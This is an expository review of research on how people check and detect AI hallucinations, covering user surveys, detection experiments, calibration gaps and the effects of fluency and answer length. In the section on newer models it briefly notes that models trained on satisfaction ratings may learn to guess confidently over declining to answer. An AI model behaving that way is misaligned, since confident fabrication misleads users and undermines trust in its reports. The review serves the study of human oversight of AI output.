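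### How many people say they check

Surveys of students and workers cover verification more directly. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* describes King's College London's 2026 survey of UK students. Resume Now, which offers an AI tool for writing résumés, asked workers how often they review AI output. The Conway Daily Sun's article reports a survey of 500 US workers on 1 September 2026, paid for by the law firm Kolmogorov Law.

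| Survey | Respondents | What they said they do | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | Verify the information they receive | Always 38%, selectively 51%, never 11% |
| Times Higher Education | UK students | Verify the final output | Always 15%, usually 28%, rarely or never 19% |
| Resume Now | Workers | Review AI output | Every time 40%, mostly 25%, only when something seems off 17%, usually trust it as it is 18% |
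| The Conway Daily Sun | 500 US workers who use AI | Independently verify an answer before acting on it or passing it on | Always 35%, usually 33%, sometimes 26%, rarely or never 6% |

Descriptions of how often workers check AI answers depend on which survey responses a writer groups together. The Conway Daily Sun's headline says that two-thirds of workers don't always check, which is true of 65% of them. It could as accurately have said that two-thirds always or usually check, since 68% do. The headline of a TechRadar article by Cawley (2026), *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, says that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. Both surveys of workers in the table show much higher rates of checking than that.

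The same ambiguity explains some apparent conflicts between surveys. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026), nearly nine in ten engineers and engineering students say they verify AI output before relying on it. Both findings could be true of the same people if they check some answers and not others. In Ryser and colleagues' own survey, 89% verify at least sometimes, but 62% don't always verify.

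The word "review" is also ambiguous, since someone can review an answer by reading it through without comparing it with anything. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports another Resume Now survey, in which 97% of workers said they rely on human judgment first. That survey asked whether people turn to themselves and their colleagues before AI. A worker could do so on every important decision and still paste a chatbot's figures into a report without reading them.

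Survey results on dependence are equally mixed. SurveyMonkey (2026) concluded from a survey with the broadcaster CNBC that workers who use AI "show no signs of overreliance". In a survey for the software company GoTo, reported by Fair Play Talks, nearly half of employees said they rely on AI too heavily. Both results reflect people's opinions of their own habits, not measurements of overreliance.

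People who say they always verify AI answers may not always do so. In the Kolmogorov Law survey, 42% of respondents admitted going ahead with an answer they suspected was wrong, because it was quicker or because the AI sounded confident. Among the 173 who said they always verify, the figure was 40%. They may have checked without being able to tell whether the answer was right, or they may have described what they usually intend to do and forgotten the exceptions. They were also about as likely as the whole sample to report problems at work from wrong AI answers (32% against 30%). However, a group of 173 is too small to rule out a modest benefit from checking, and people who check may also notice more of the problems.

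Several sponsors have a stake in the results. A law firm can gain clients when employers worry about liability, and Omni Calculator, which paid for the engineering survey, runs a website of calculators that compete with chatbots at arithmetic. The Conversation's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* discloses that KPMG's Australian firm helps fund the Melbourne research. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but the university's study has a much larger sample than the commercial polls.

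### Low trust and heavy use

The Melbourne and KPMG study covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that over two-thirds of them used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares the results with an earlier survey in 17 countries and finds that use has risen markedly since 2022 while trust has fallen. In Omni Calculator's survey of engineers and students, 86% used AI and 6% trusted its results without hesitation. In a King's College London survey of 2,000 people in the UK, 48% said they would rather avoid AI, but 43% expected to use it in future and 26% did not.

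Distrusting AI and using its answers unchecked are less contradictory than they seem, because surveys ask about trust in AI as a whole, while users decide about one answer at a time. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents trusts ChatGPT completely when a wrong answer is acceptable, and 70–80% when the answer has to be correct. Many of the others use it for brainstorming or for rewording their own text, where a false statement does less damage or is easier to spot. People who distrust a tool can also find that using it unchecked saves them more time than they lose to its errors.

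Checking may take up a good deal of that time. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower, not faster* reports a survey, commissioned by the AI company UnlikelyAI, in which employees of large UK organisations spent almost as long checking or redoing AI's work as they spent using AI. Because the figure includes redoing work, it overstates the time spent on checking alone.

Knowing about hallucinations does not always reduce trust. Of Ryser and colleagues' respondents, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Some of those whose trust had fallen a lot first learned about hallucinations from an example in the questionnaire. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

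### Errors that nobody reports

People can't report errors they never noticed. Of Ryser and colleagues' respondents, 18% said they had never encountered a hallucination, but they may have asked easy questions or failed to notice the hallucinations. One respondent who had not seen any added, "I can't rule out being affected". In the Kolmogorov Law survey, 24% were unsure whether a wrong AI answer had ever caused a problem in their work.

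The number of errors a user reports depends on how many they received and what share they caught. Someone who receives ten false answers and catches three will report as many as someone who receives three and catches them all. Surveys that count reported errors therefore can't measure how well people spot them. Only two of Shoufan and Esmaeil's 63 students said outright that they could not identify hallucinations. In Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise*, however, 28% of UK workers worried about being able to identify errors and bias.

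Unnoticed errors also distort people's ideas of what an error looks like. Suppose that 20 of every 100 false answers contain something odd, and that users catch 15 of those and 5 of the other 80. Three-quarters of the errors they remember will contain something odd, so oddness will seem an excellent sign of error, even though 80% of the false answers lacked it. This may partly explain why so many of Ryser and colleagues' respondents named poor content quality.

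The errors people remember are subject to the same bias. Nearly a quarter of the students' 87 comments about problems concerned wrong or nonexistent citations, more than any other type. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect this is because citations are easy to verify, while flawed reasoning goes unnoticed because it takes expertise to detect. Illingworth now mostly finds overclaims, which a student who checks only that a reference exists will miss.

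## Experiments on telling true answers from fabricated ones

Participants in these experiments usually read a question and an AI's answer, then say how accurate they think it is. Experimenters who plant false answers know how many each participant saw, so they can count the errors people miss as well as the ones they catch.

### Small and large distortions

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, ran an early study of this kind with 419 people in the US. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that invite common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each. The first was a genuine answer, which they checked by hand. For the second, a minor hallucination, they told the model to change small details and keep the answer believable. For the third, a major hallucination, they asked for substantial and noticeable fabrications.

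One question was about Napoleon's height. The genuine answer gave 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average. The answer with a minor hallucination gave 5 feet 4 inches, notably short for his era, and the one with a major hallucination gave 7 feet 2 inches.

Each participant rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

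| Answer | Warning | Average rating | Called accurate | Unsure | Called inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No | 3.98 | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| Genuine | Yes | 4.00 | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Minor hallucination | No | 3.29 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Minor hallucination | Yes | 3.13 | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Major hallucination | No | 2.56 | 27% | 24% | 48% |
| Major hallucination | Yes | 2.30 | 23% | 20% | 57% |

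On average, participants put the three kinds of answer in the right order. But without a warning, they called half of the minor hallucinations accurate and only a quarter inaccurate.

A minor hallucination is hard to spot because it looks plausible. Almost anyone would reject the claim that Napoleon was seven feet tall, but rejecting 5 feet 4 requires knowing his height. That figure also fits the popular belief that he was tiny, so a reader who judges by surprise is more likely to doubt the genuine answer. The rating scale may exaggerate the difficulty, though. Most of a minor hallucination can be true, so a reader who suspects one detail might still reasonably rate the whole answer 4.

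Experts, too, caught larger errors more often. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts reviewed the system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment could tell genuine answers from false ones, though not well. They rejected 25% of minor hallucinations and 9% of genuine answers, whereas someone who was only guessing would reject both equally often. Nahar and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in describing the detection rates without a warning, 25% and 48%, as at or below chance.

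The same percentages give a rough estimate of d′, a measure of how well participants told accurate answers from hallucinated ones. If an answer counts as accepted only when participants called it accurate, d′ rises with the warning from about 0.59 to 0.69 for minor hallucinations and from 1.20 to 1.33 for major ones. If "unsure" also counts as acceptance, it rises from 0.70 to 0.93 for minor hallucinations and from 1.33 to 1.59 for major ones.

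So this warning helped participants tell true answers from fabricated ones, whereas the user in the earlier worked example only became warier. The gain was small. The average rating of minor hallucinations fell by 0.16 of a point, and warned participants still called 46% of them accurate. Nahar and colleagues note that their participants were fairly educated and used to technology, and that a warning may help less when people know too little to act on it.

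Afterwards, participants picked from a list their reasons for judging answers as hallucinated. The most common were unverifiable claims (71%), logical errors (58%) and a lack of common sense (58%). By contrast, only 5% of people in Ryser and colleagues' survey mentioned intuition and common sense when describing how they recognised hallucinations. A list may remind people of reasons they would not have thought of themselves. The most common reason is also puzzling, because a reader can't know that a claim is unverifiable without trying to verify it.

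### Adding search results

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) let some participants check answers using Google. Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers, three of each kind, written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to search Google, using a prefilled query they could edit, and upload a screenshot of what they found. All participants rated their confidence in each judgment and, at the end, the AI as a whole.

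| Average rating, out of 5 | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy: minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy: major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Own confidence: genuine | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Own confidence: minor hallucination | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Own confidence: major hallucination | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
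| The AI overall | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Both fixed search results and participants' own searches made false answers less believable. Ratings of genuine answers stayed the same with fixed results and rose when people searched for themselves, so the search results did not simply make people warier of all answers. The gap in ratings between genuine answers and minor hallucinations was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with participants' own searches.

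Even then, the average rating of minor hallucinations stayed above the midpoint of the scale, although about nine in ten search results contained a correct answer to the question. A web page can answer the question correctly without mentioning the detail that the model changed, so readers who look only for agreement on the main point may be reassured.

People's own searches raised their belief in genuine answers, but fixed results didn't, and it is unclear why. The two sets of results were equally relevant and equally often correct. Nahar and colleagues think people may discount evidence that an AI supplies for its own answer. The difference was barely statistically significant, and they ask for a replication.

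In all three groups, participants were least confident about minor hallucinations, so they had some sense of where their judgment was weak. Searching for themselves, rather than seeing fixed results, made people more confident about major hallucinations but no better at detecting them. People who enjoy effortful thinking were more confident about every kind of answer but better only at spotting major hallucinations. Motivation seems to help people spot visible errors but to be little help with errors that take knowledge to find.

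Search results also lowered people's opinion of the AI, which the researchers see as a dilemma for developers. But six of every nine answers were false, so a low opinion was justified. The same feature might raise people's opinion of a chatbot that is usually right.

### Laypeople judging medical answers

Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, in *MEDHALU* (2026), compared how well medical experts, laypeople and AI models detect false medical answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer health questions, deliberately hallucinating about three-quarters of the answers. Thirty people with medical degrees and thirty with no medical background then judged a sample of 500 answers, with three people from each group judging each answer.

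Plain accuracy is misleading here because about 74% of the answers were hallucinated, so a judge who called every answer hallucinated would be right that often. A better measure averages the share of hallucinated answers a judge catches and the share of sound answers the judge accepts. Anyone who can't tell the two apart scores 50% on this measure, however suspicious or trusting they are. The table gives it in brackets after plain accuracy.

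| Source of the questions | Experts | Laypeople | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA: short questions based on health articles | 81% (84%) | 67% (75%) | 57% (67%) |
| MedicationQA: short consumer questions, mostly about drugs | 73% (73%) | 58% (61%) | 55% (64%) |
| LiveQA: longer consumer questions | 59% (58%) | 51% (54%) | 57% (53%) |

On the HealthQA questions, laypeople's two scores imply that they caught about 59% of the hallucinated answers and accepted about 91% of the sound ones. Experts accepted sound answers about as often but caught nearly 80% of the hallucinated ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more willing to reject answers. On the LiveQA questions, which average 42 words and often describe a personal situation, laypeople performed close to chance and experts did only slightly better.

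The experts said they used both trusted health websites and their own knowledge, so their lead over laypeople reflects checking as well as training. Some of the errors needed no medical knowledge to spot. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for three types of hallucination. In one type, the answer contradicts itself, for example by attributing allergies to fresh fruit and then recommending a diet of it.

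The labels are also a problem, because they depend on what the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to write. Agarwal and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between the experts and these labels, which is hard to reconcile with expert accuracy of 59% to 81%.

In these experiments, the researchers asked the model to write false answers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) instead used errors that arose naturally. This preprint later appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). The researchers gave GPT-3, an early model, 150 questions that patients had posted on a health website. Four physicians judged the answers and rated 56% as highly accurate. For the rest, most of the physicians' verdicts were "maybe" or worse.

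In the main experiment, 96 laypeople read some of these answers, mixed with replies that doctors had written on the website, without knowing which were which. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' replies. Treating the low-accuracy answers as false gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a response bias of −1.4, meaning that participants accepted nearly all of both kinds of AI answer and were poor at telling them apart. They were also about as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as high-accuracy advice (3.85 and 4.00 out of 5).

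These answers were doubtful rather than plainly false, however, so accepting one was not always a mistake. The doctors' replies were often hurried and full of typing errors. Participants found them harder to understand than the AI's answers, which may help explain why they judged fewer of the doctors' replies valid. In a further experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI. Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

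In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), laypeople were much better at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice. The 115 participants read three chatbot replies, two accurate and one inaccurate, about each of five health problems. They agreed that the advice was accurate in 75% of judgments of accurate replies and 23% of judgments of inaccurate ones, a d′ of about 1.4. Acceptance of inaccurate advice ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with visual disturbance, where bad advice could do more harm.

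The design made the task easier than judging AI answers in everyday use. Participants could compare the three replies about each problem, and the inaccurate one always came second. An AI tool had also written the inaccurate replies on request, and Denecke and Gabarron labelled them as inaccurate without consulting a clinician. Together, the two studies suggest that people find deliberate falsehoods easier to spot than GPT-3's natural errors, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

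### Newer models

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent replication. It used answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in October 2025. The 599 participants rated genuine answers about 0.8 points more accurate than hallucinated ones. The overall average was 3.5, which implies scores of about 3.9 for genuine answers and 3.1 for hallucinated ones. The gap was larger for participants who were comfortable with uncertainty (0.93) than for those who disliked it (0.72).

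In the two earlier studies, without warnings or search results, the gap was 0.3 to 0.7 points for minor hallucinations and 1.0 to 1.4 for major ones. The new figure lies between these two ranges, so the comparison doesn't suggest that newer models' fabrications are harder to spot. But this is a weak test, because the researchers again told the models what to fabricate, and kept a false answer only if two other AI models agreed that it didn't imply the genuine one. That procedure favors clear errors over overclaims, which often stay close to the truth.

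For some participants, the AI also refused to answer two or four of the 18 questions. They were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations, even though they rated hallucinations as less accurate than genuine answers. Their average accuracy rating of 3.1 for hallucinations means they half believed them, and a possibly correct answer is more useful than none, so the result doesn't show that people like answers they know to be false. Nahar and colleagues warn that models trained on such satisfaction ratings may learn to guess. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks.

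Refusals didn't make participants trust the system's other answers more, although a model that declines to guess ought to be right more often when it does answer. Explaining a refusal, for example by saying that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with it from 1.2 to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no reliable difference when they were frequent.

These results don't show how well people detect the mistakes that current models make on their own. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), which collects errors from real conversations, argues that induced hallucinations inevitably differ from natural ones. Natural errors are also much rarer than the errors in these experiments, which made up half or more of what participants saw. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), for example, recent models invented between 3.6% and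 5.0% of the software packages they named. The lowest rate was about the same as the best 2024 model's.

### When errors are rare

The rarity of errors changes how suspicious a sensible reader should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people work with AI, gives the standard rule from signal detection theory. A reader's impression of an answer is evidence of error to the extent that false answers produce it more often than true ones. The reader should reject the answer when that ratio exceeds

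β = [P(true) / P(false)] × [cost of rejecting a true answer / cost of accepting a false one]

Each cost is the full difference between making the wrong decision and making the right one.

If half the answers are false, a reader with a d′ of 1 who considers both mistakes equally bad has a β of 1 and does best by rejecting 69% of false answers and 31% of true ones. If only 5% are false, β is 19, and the reader does best by rejecting almost nothing, which catches fewer than 1% of the errors. If accepting a false answer is then ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, β falls to 1.9, and the best rates are 44% of false answers and 13% of true ones. The same person can therefore catch most errors in an experiment and hardly any in daily life without becoming less able or less careful.

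Participants may not adjust this much. In Nahar and colleagues' 2024 experiment, two-thirds of the answers were false, yet participants called only 9% of the genuine ones inaccurate. They could not know what share of the answers was false and seem to have assumed that most were true, as they might in everyday use.

Suppose participants judged 1,000 everyday answers in the same way, and 50 of those answers contained a minor hallucination. Without a warning, they would reject about 13 of the 50 false answers and 82 of the 950 true ones. Most of the rejected answers would be true, which is another reason to check doubtful answers instead of discarding them.

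### Judging on request and noticing unprompted

Asking people how accurate an answer is alerts them that it may be wrong. In everyday use nobody asks, and the possibility may not occur to them, just as few of Clare's participants thought about honesty until someone raised it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment on AI-assisted classification, suggests that alerting people matters. In it, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could make mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who had not been told.

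Nahar and colleagues' 2024 experiment included a measure closer to ordinary behavior: participants could like, dislike or share each answer before rating it. They shared 15% of genuine answers, 12% of minor hallucinations and 11% of major ones, a far smaller difference than in their accuracy ratings. The warning led them to dislike more of the false answers but had no effect on sharing. However, people share things for reasons other than accuracy, and after the first answer participants knew they would be asked about accuracy.

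Nahar and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which people used an AI-generated persona, a fictional character built from data, to answer questions. When the data didn't contain an answer, the persona made one up 52% of the time. Users accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases.

In other respects, participants are at a disadvantage compared with real users. Most can't look anything up or ask a follow-up question, and they earn the same fee whether or not they judge well. They also read answers to other people's questions. Shekar and colleagues' participants had to imagine being the patient. A real patient knows which symptoms they have and may notice advice that doesn't fit. Illingworth caught the invented 27% because the paper was his own. But people also use chatbots for subjects they know little about, where they don't have this advantage.

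In the 2025 search experiment, search results widened the gap between genuine answers and minor hallucinations by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which indicates how much participants lose when they can't look things up. But those participants either had the results on the screen already or were required to search. A real user who doesn't search gets none of this benefit, and nobody asks them whether the answer is accurate. These experiments therefore probably overstate how many errors people notice in answers they don't check.

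## What fluency and length do to belief

In the experiments on telling true answers from fabricated ones, researchers changed the facts and mostly kept the style the same. Few have varied the writing separately from the facts, which is necessary to find out whether polish or length itself makes an answer more believable.

### A fluent chatbot with errors and a curt one without

In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands had participants read dialogues in which a chatbot was either fluent or curt, and either made errors or didn't. To get readers who knew the subject, they admitted only people who scored at least 7 out of 10 in a quiz on *The Lord of the Rings*. Most participants missed the errors. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system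 that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

This effect of style may be modest. Equal ratings mean only that fluency raised the score about as much as errors lowered it, and errors can't lower it much if most readers miss them. Suppose one reader in five notices the errors and takes two points off a seven-point rating. The average falls by 0.4 points, so fluent wording has to add only that much to make up for it.

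The participants' knowledge makes it more surprising that they missed the errors, though someone who scores 7 out of 10 on a quiz may not know the particular facts that the chatbot got wrong. Other participants may have known those facts and still not noticed the mistake, just as most people don't notice that the name should be Noah when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark.

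It is also unclear why the curt chatbot did no better. A curt answer is short, but it may also be blunt, choppy or unhelpful, and readers could mark it down for any of these. To separate these effects, a study would also need to test a polished short answer and a clumsy long one.

People who evaluate AI answers for research can also let style influence their judgment of substance. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several anonymised models over three rounds. They assessed logical reasoning, coherence, usefulness, language and the reliability of citations, among other things, but often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible.

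That fits the Radboud result, since a good impression of the writing could raise the rating for accuracy. But Oliveira and colleagues changed both the tasks and the evaluation method between rounds, replacing rating scales with checklists, so the density of the tasks may not explain the difference. The later errors may also have been harder to find. Early ones were often factual mistakes or unstable reasoning, while later ones were distortions of meaning in fluent, well-structured text.

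Older research supports this. Researchers at Purdue University examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found misinformation in 52% of them. According to Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024), people were still more likely to trust the answers because they found the chatbot polite and well-spoken. The answers were also wordier than human ones, so the effects of polish and length are again hard to separate.

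### Measuring the calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in an AI's answer and the model's confidence, based on its internal probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this gap with 301 participants and three models.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 1. The model's confidence was the probability of the letter it chose. For trivia questions with short written answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

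Participants never saw these numbers. They read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In a hypothetical example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model gives its answer a 46% chance of being right and the reader gives it 95%.

A gap like that shows who is more confident, but not who is closer to the truth. The researchers therefore compared both sets of estimates with how often the answers were right. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

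ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

Suppose a participant gives each of 30 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 18 are right. The participant gives each of another 10 answers a 50% chance, and 5 are right. The participant's confidence is 30 percentage points too high for the first group and matches the share of right answers in the second, so the error is (30/40) × 0.30 + (10/40) × 0 = 0.225.

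They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who is guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers accompanied by the explanations that the models write by default.

| Model | Type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of participants' confidence |
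|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If confidence in right and wrong answers follows normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3 and an AUC of 0.75 to a d′ of about 1. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained much information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to the reader.

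Participants' calibration error was also much larger than the models', mainly because participants were overconfident in the case of the multiple-choice questions. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated. With GPT-3.5, their error was about 0.29, the same as everyone else's.

Some of this overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the models' range of confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Trusting readers look worse on such a set than they would in everyday use, as in other experiments with many wrong answers. The finding that participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones is more secure, because the AUC doesn't depend on the share of right answers.

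For the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The model was wrong about half the time overall, but participants lacked the knowledge to improve on it.

### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain their answers at three lengths, and showed the results to the other 179 participants. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave the answer and how sure the model was, but no reason. (The researchers also varied how sure the explanations sounded, which had a strong effect of its own.)

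Participants were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. The researchers had fixed the model's answer before asking it for an explanation, so the extra words could not have made the answer more accurate. The extra words also didn't help participants judge whether the answer was correct. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version, and the statistical analysis moderately favored no difference.

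Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy. They cite an experiment in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive even when the information was the same. Processing fluency is an unlikely explanation, because a long text takes more effort to read than a short one. Readers may instead be treating length as a sign of knowledge, as it often is when a person gives the explanation.

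Longer explanations also contain more reasons, however, so a reader who trusts a nine-word reply less than a full explanation may be responding to the missing reasons rather than the length. Comparing short explanations with long ones comes closer to isolating length, because both give reasons. The long ones still did better, but the evidence was weaker. The data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it didn't, compared with more than 100 times when short explanations were tested against none.

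A smaller and newer experiment found a different pattern. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis intact. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. The first two columns of figures come from their statistical model, and d′ is calculated from them.

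| Length of answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 1.0 |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 0.3 |

Participants accepted wrong answers most often when the answers were short, and they couldn't tell short right answers from short wrong ones at all. Averaged over right and wrong answers, they accepted about 74% of both the short and the long ones, so short answers were no less believable than long ones. They accepted fewer medium-length answers, almost entirely because they rejected more of the wrong ones.

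A few unusual questions could have produced this result. With only seven wrong answers spread over three lengths, the estimates are imprecise. The share of wrong answers that participants caught could plausibly lie between 36% and 71% at medium length, and between 13% and 42% for short answers. Each question also had an answer of only one length, so the questions with medium-length answers may have been easier. And because the analysis in the wrong answers was sound, a careful reader could notice that the conclusion contradicted it, a clue that most fabricated answers don't contain. One participant remarked on "a switch at the end".

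The evidence on length is therefore limited and mixed. The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues deserves more weight because it had more participants and compared different lengths of explanation for the same answers. However, two of its three models were already old when it appeared. In both experiments the long explanations were only about a paragraph, so we can't tell from either how people respond to a full page.

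### Are long answers wrong more often?

Steyvers and colleagues attached explanations of different lengths to the same answers, so length did not indicate whether an answer was correct. In everyday use, length might be somewhat informative, and some of the students who described how they spot hallucinations distrusted overlong answers.

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) found some support for this suspicion. They asked 14 models to answer questions as concisely as possible. The correct answers were at most three tokens long (a token is a short word or part of one), and they counted any longer response as verbose. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied "It is very large" instead of 3,029. When asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the correct answer was bunny costumes. Other verbose responses repeated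 the question or added unrequested details.

Zhang and colleagues call this verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. They measured the uncertainty of four models and found that it rose with the length of the response.

They scored each response by how much of the correct answer it contained. Averaged over models and five sets of questions, concise responses scored about 55% and verbose ones about 42%. Extra words give a response more chances to match, so this method favors verbose responses and the true difference may be larger. There were exceptions, such as one set of questions on which Claude 3 Haiku's verbose responses scored 9 points higher than its concise ones.

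These figures allow a rough estimate of how well verbosity signals a wrong answer. About a third of the responses were verbose. If the scores are treated as shares of right answers, about 40% of wrong answers were verbose, compared with 29% of right ones, a ratio of 1.4. At that ratio, a verbose answer from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would have about a 7% chance of being wrong. Verbosity is therefore a weak cue and would seldom change whether an answer is worth checking.

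The models had clear instructions to be concise, and a four-word response counted as verbose. Errors were associated with using more words than the question needed, which is different from length itself. An essay may be long because the user asked for one. The student who distrusted "over explaining something simple" was using a better cue than someone who distrusts every long answer.

In mathematics too, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that models' incorrect responses were generally much longer than their correct ones. But harder problems need longer solutions and produce more mistakes, so difficulty could explain much of this difference. If it does, a user who already knows that a problem is hard can infer little from a solution's length about whether it is correct.

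### Telling a chatbot to be brief

Asking for short answers won't necessarily help, even if wordy ones are wrong more often. A model that pads its answer when it is uncertain may be just as uncertain when it has to be brief, and the reader loses the padding as a warning sign.

Brevity can also make answers worse. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tests by the AI testing company Giskard. One test used questions based on satirical articles and misleading posts, so a good answer had to reject the premise. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. An example of a bad answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister. When the instructions asked for a brief answer, 11 of the 17 models did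 significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that this happens because a rebuttal takes space. A model has to point out the false premise, explain the mistake and give the correct information, and under a tight limit it tends to give a short fabrication instead. That is plausible, though "No country plans to do this" would fit within most limits. A request for brevity may also make a model more likely to answer directly in the form the question implies, such as by naming a country.

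Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found the opposite effect on other questions. He tested 31 models on 1,485 standard benchmark problems and selected the 115 where small models did better than large ones. He then asked four large models to answer those problems briefly, for example in under 50 words for mathematics. Their accuracy rose 26 percentage points from 40%, and he attributes the gain to the models overelaborating less. Asking for only the final answer, without reasoning, lowered accuracy in both small and large models, so some reasoning seems to help.

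His selection of problems probably exaggerates the benefit of brevity. Large models had done badly on these 115 problems under ordinary instructions, so almost any change of instructions had a good chance of improving their results. He did not test brevity on the other 92% of problems, where it might have made no difference or done harm. Even among the selected problems, brevity did not narrow the gap between large and small models on reading comprehension, which requires combining information from several sentences.

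The two findings are compatible if the effect of brevity depends on the task. Each extra step in a calculation is another chance to make a mistake, but a reply to a question with a false premise may need extra words to correct it. Asking for short answers is therefore riskiest when the user may be wrong about something. Users also can't always tell why an answer is short. A company can instruct its chatbot to be concise to save money or time, and users usually don't see those instructions.

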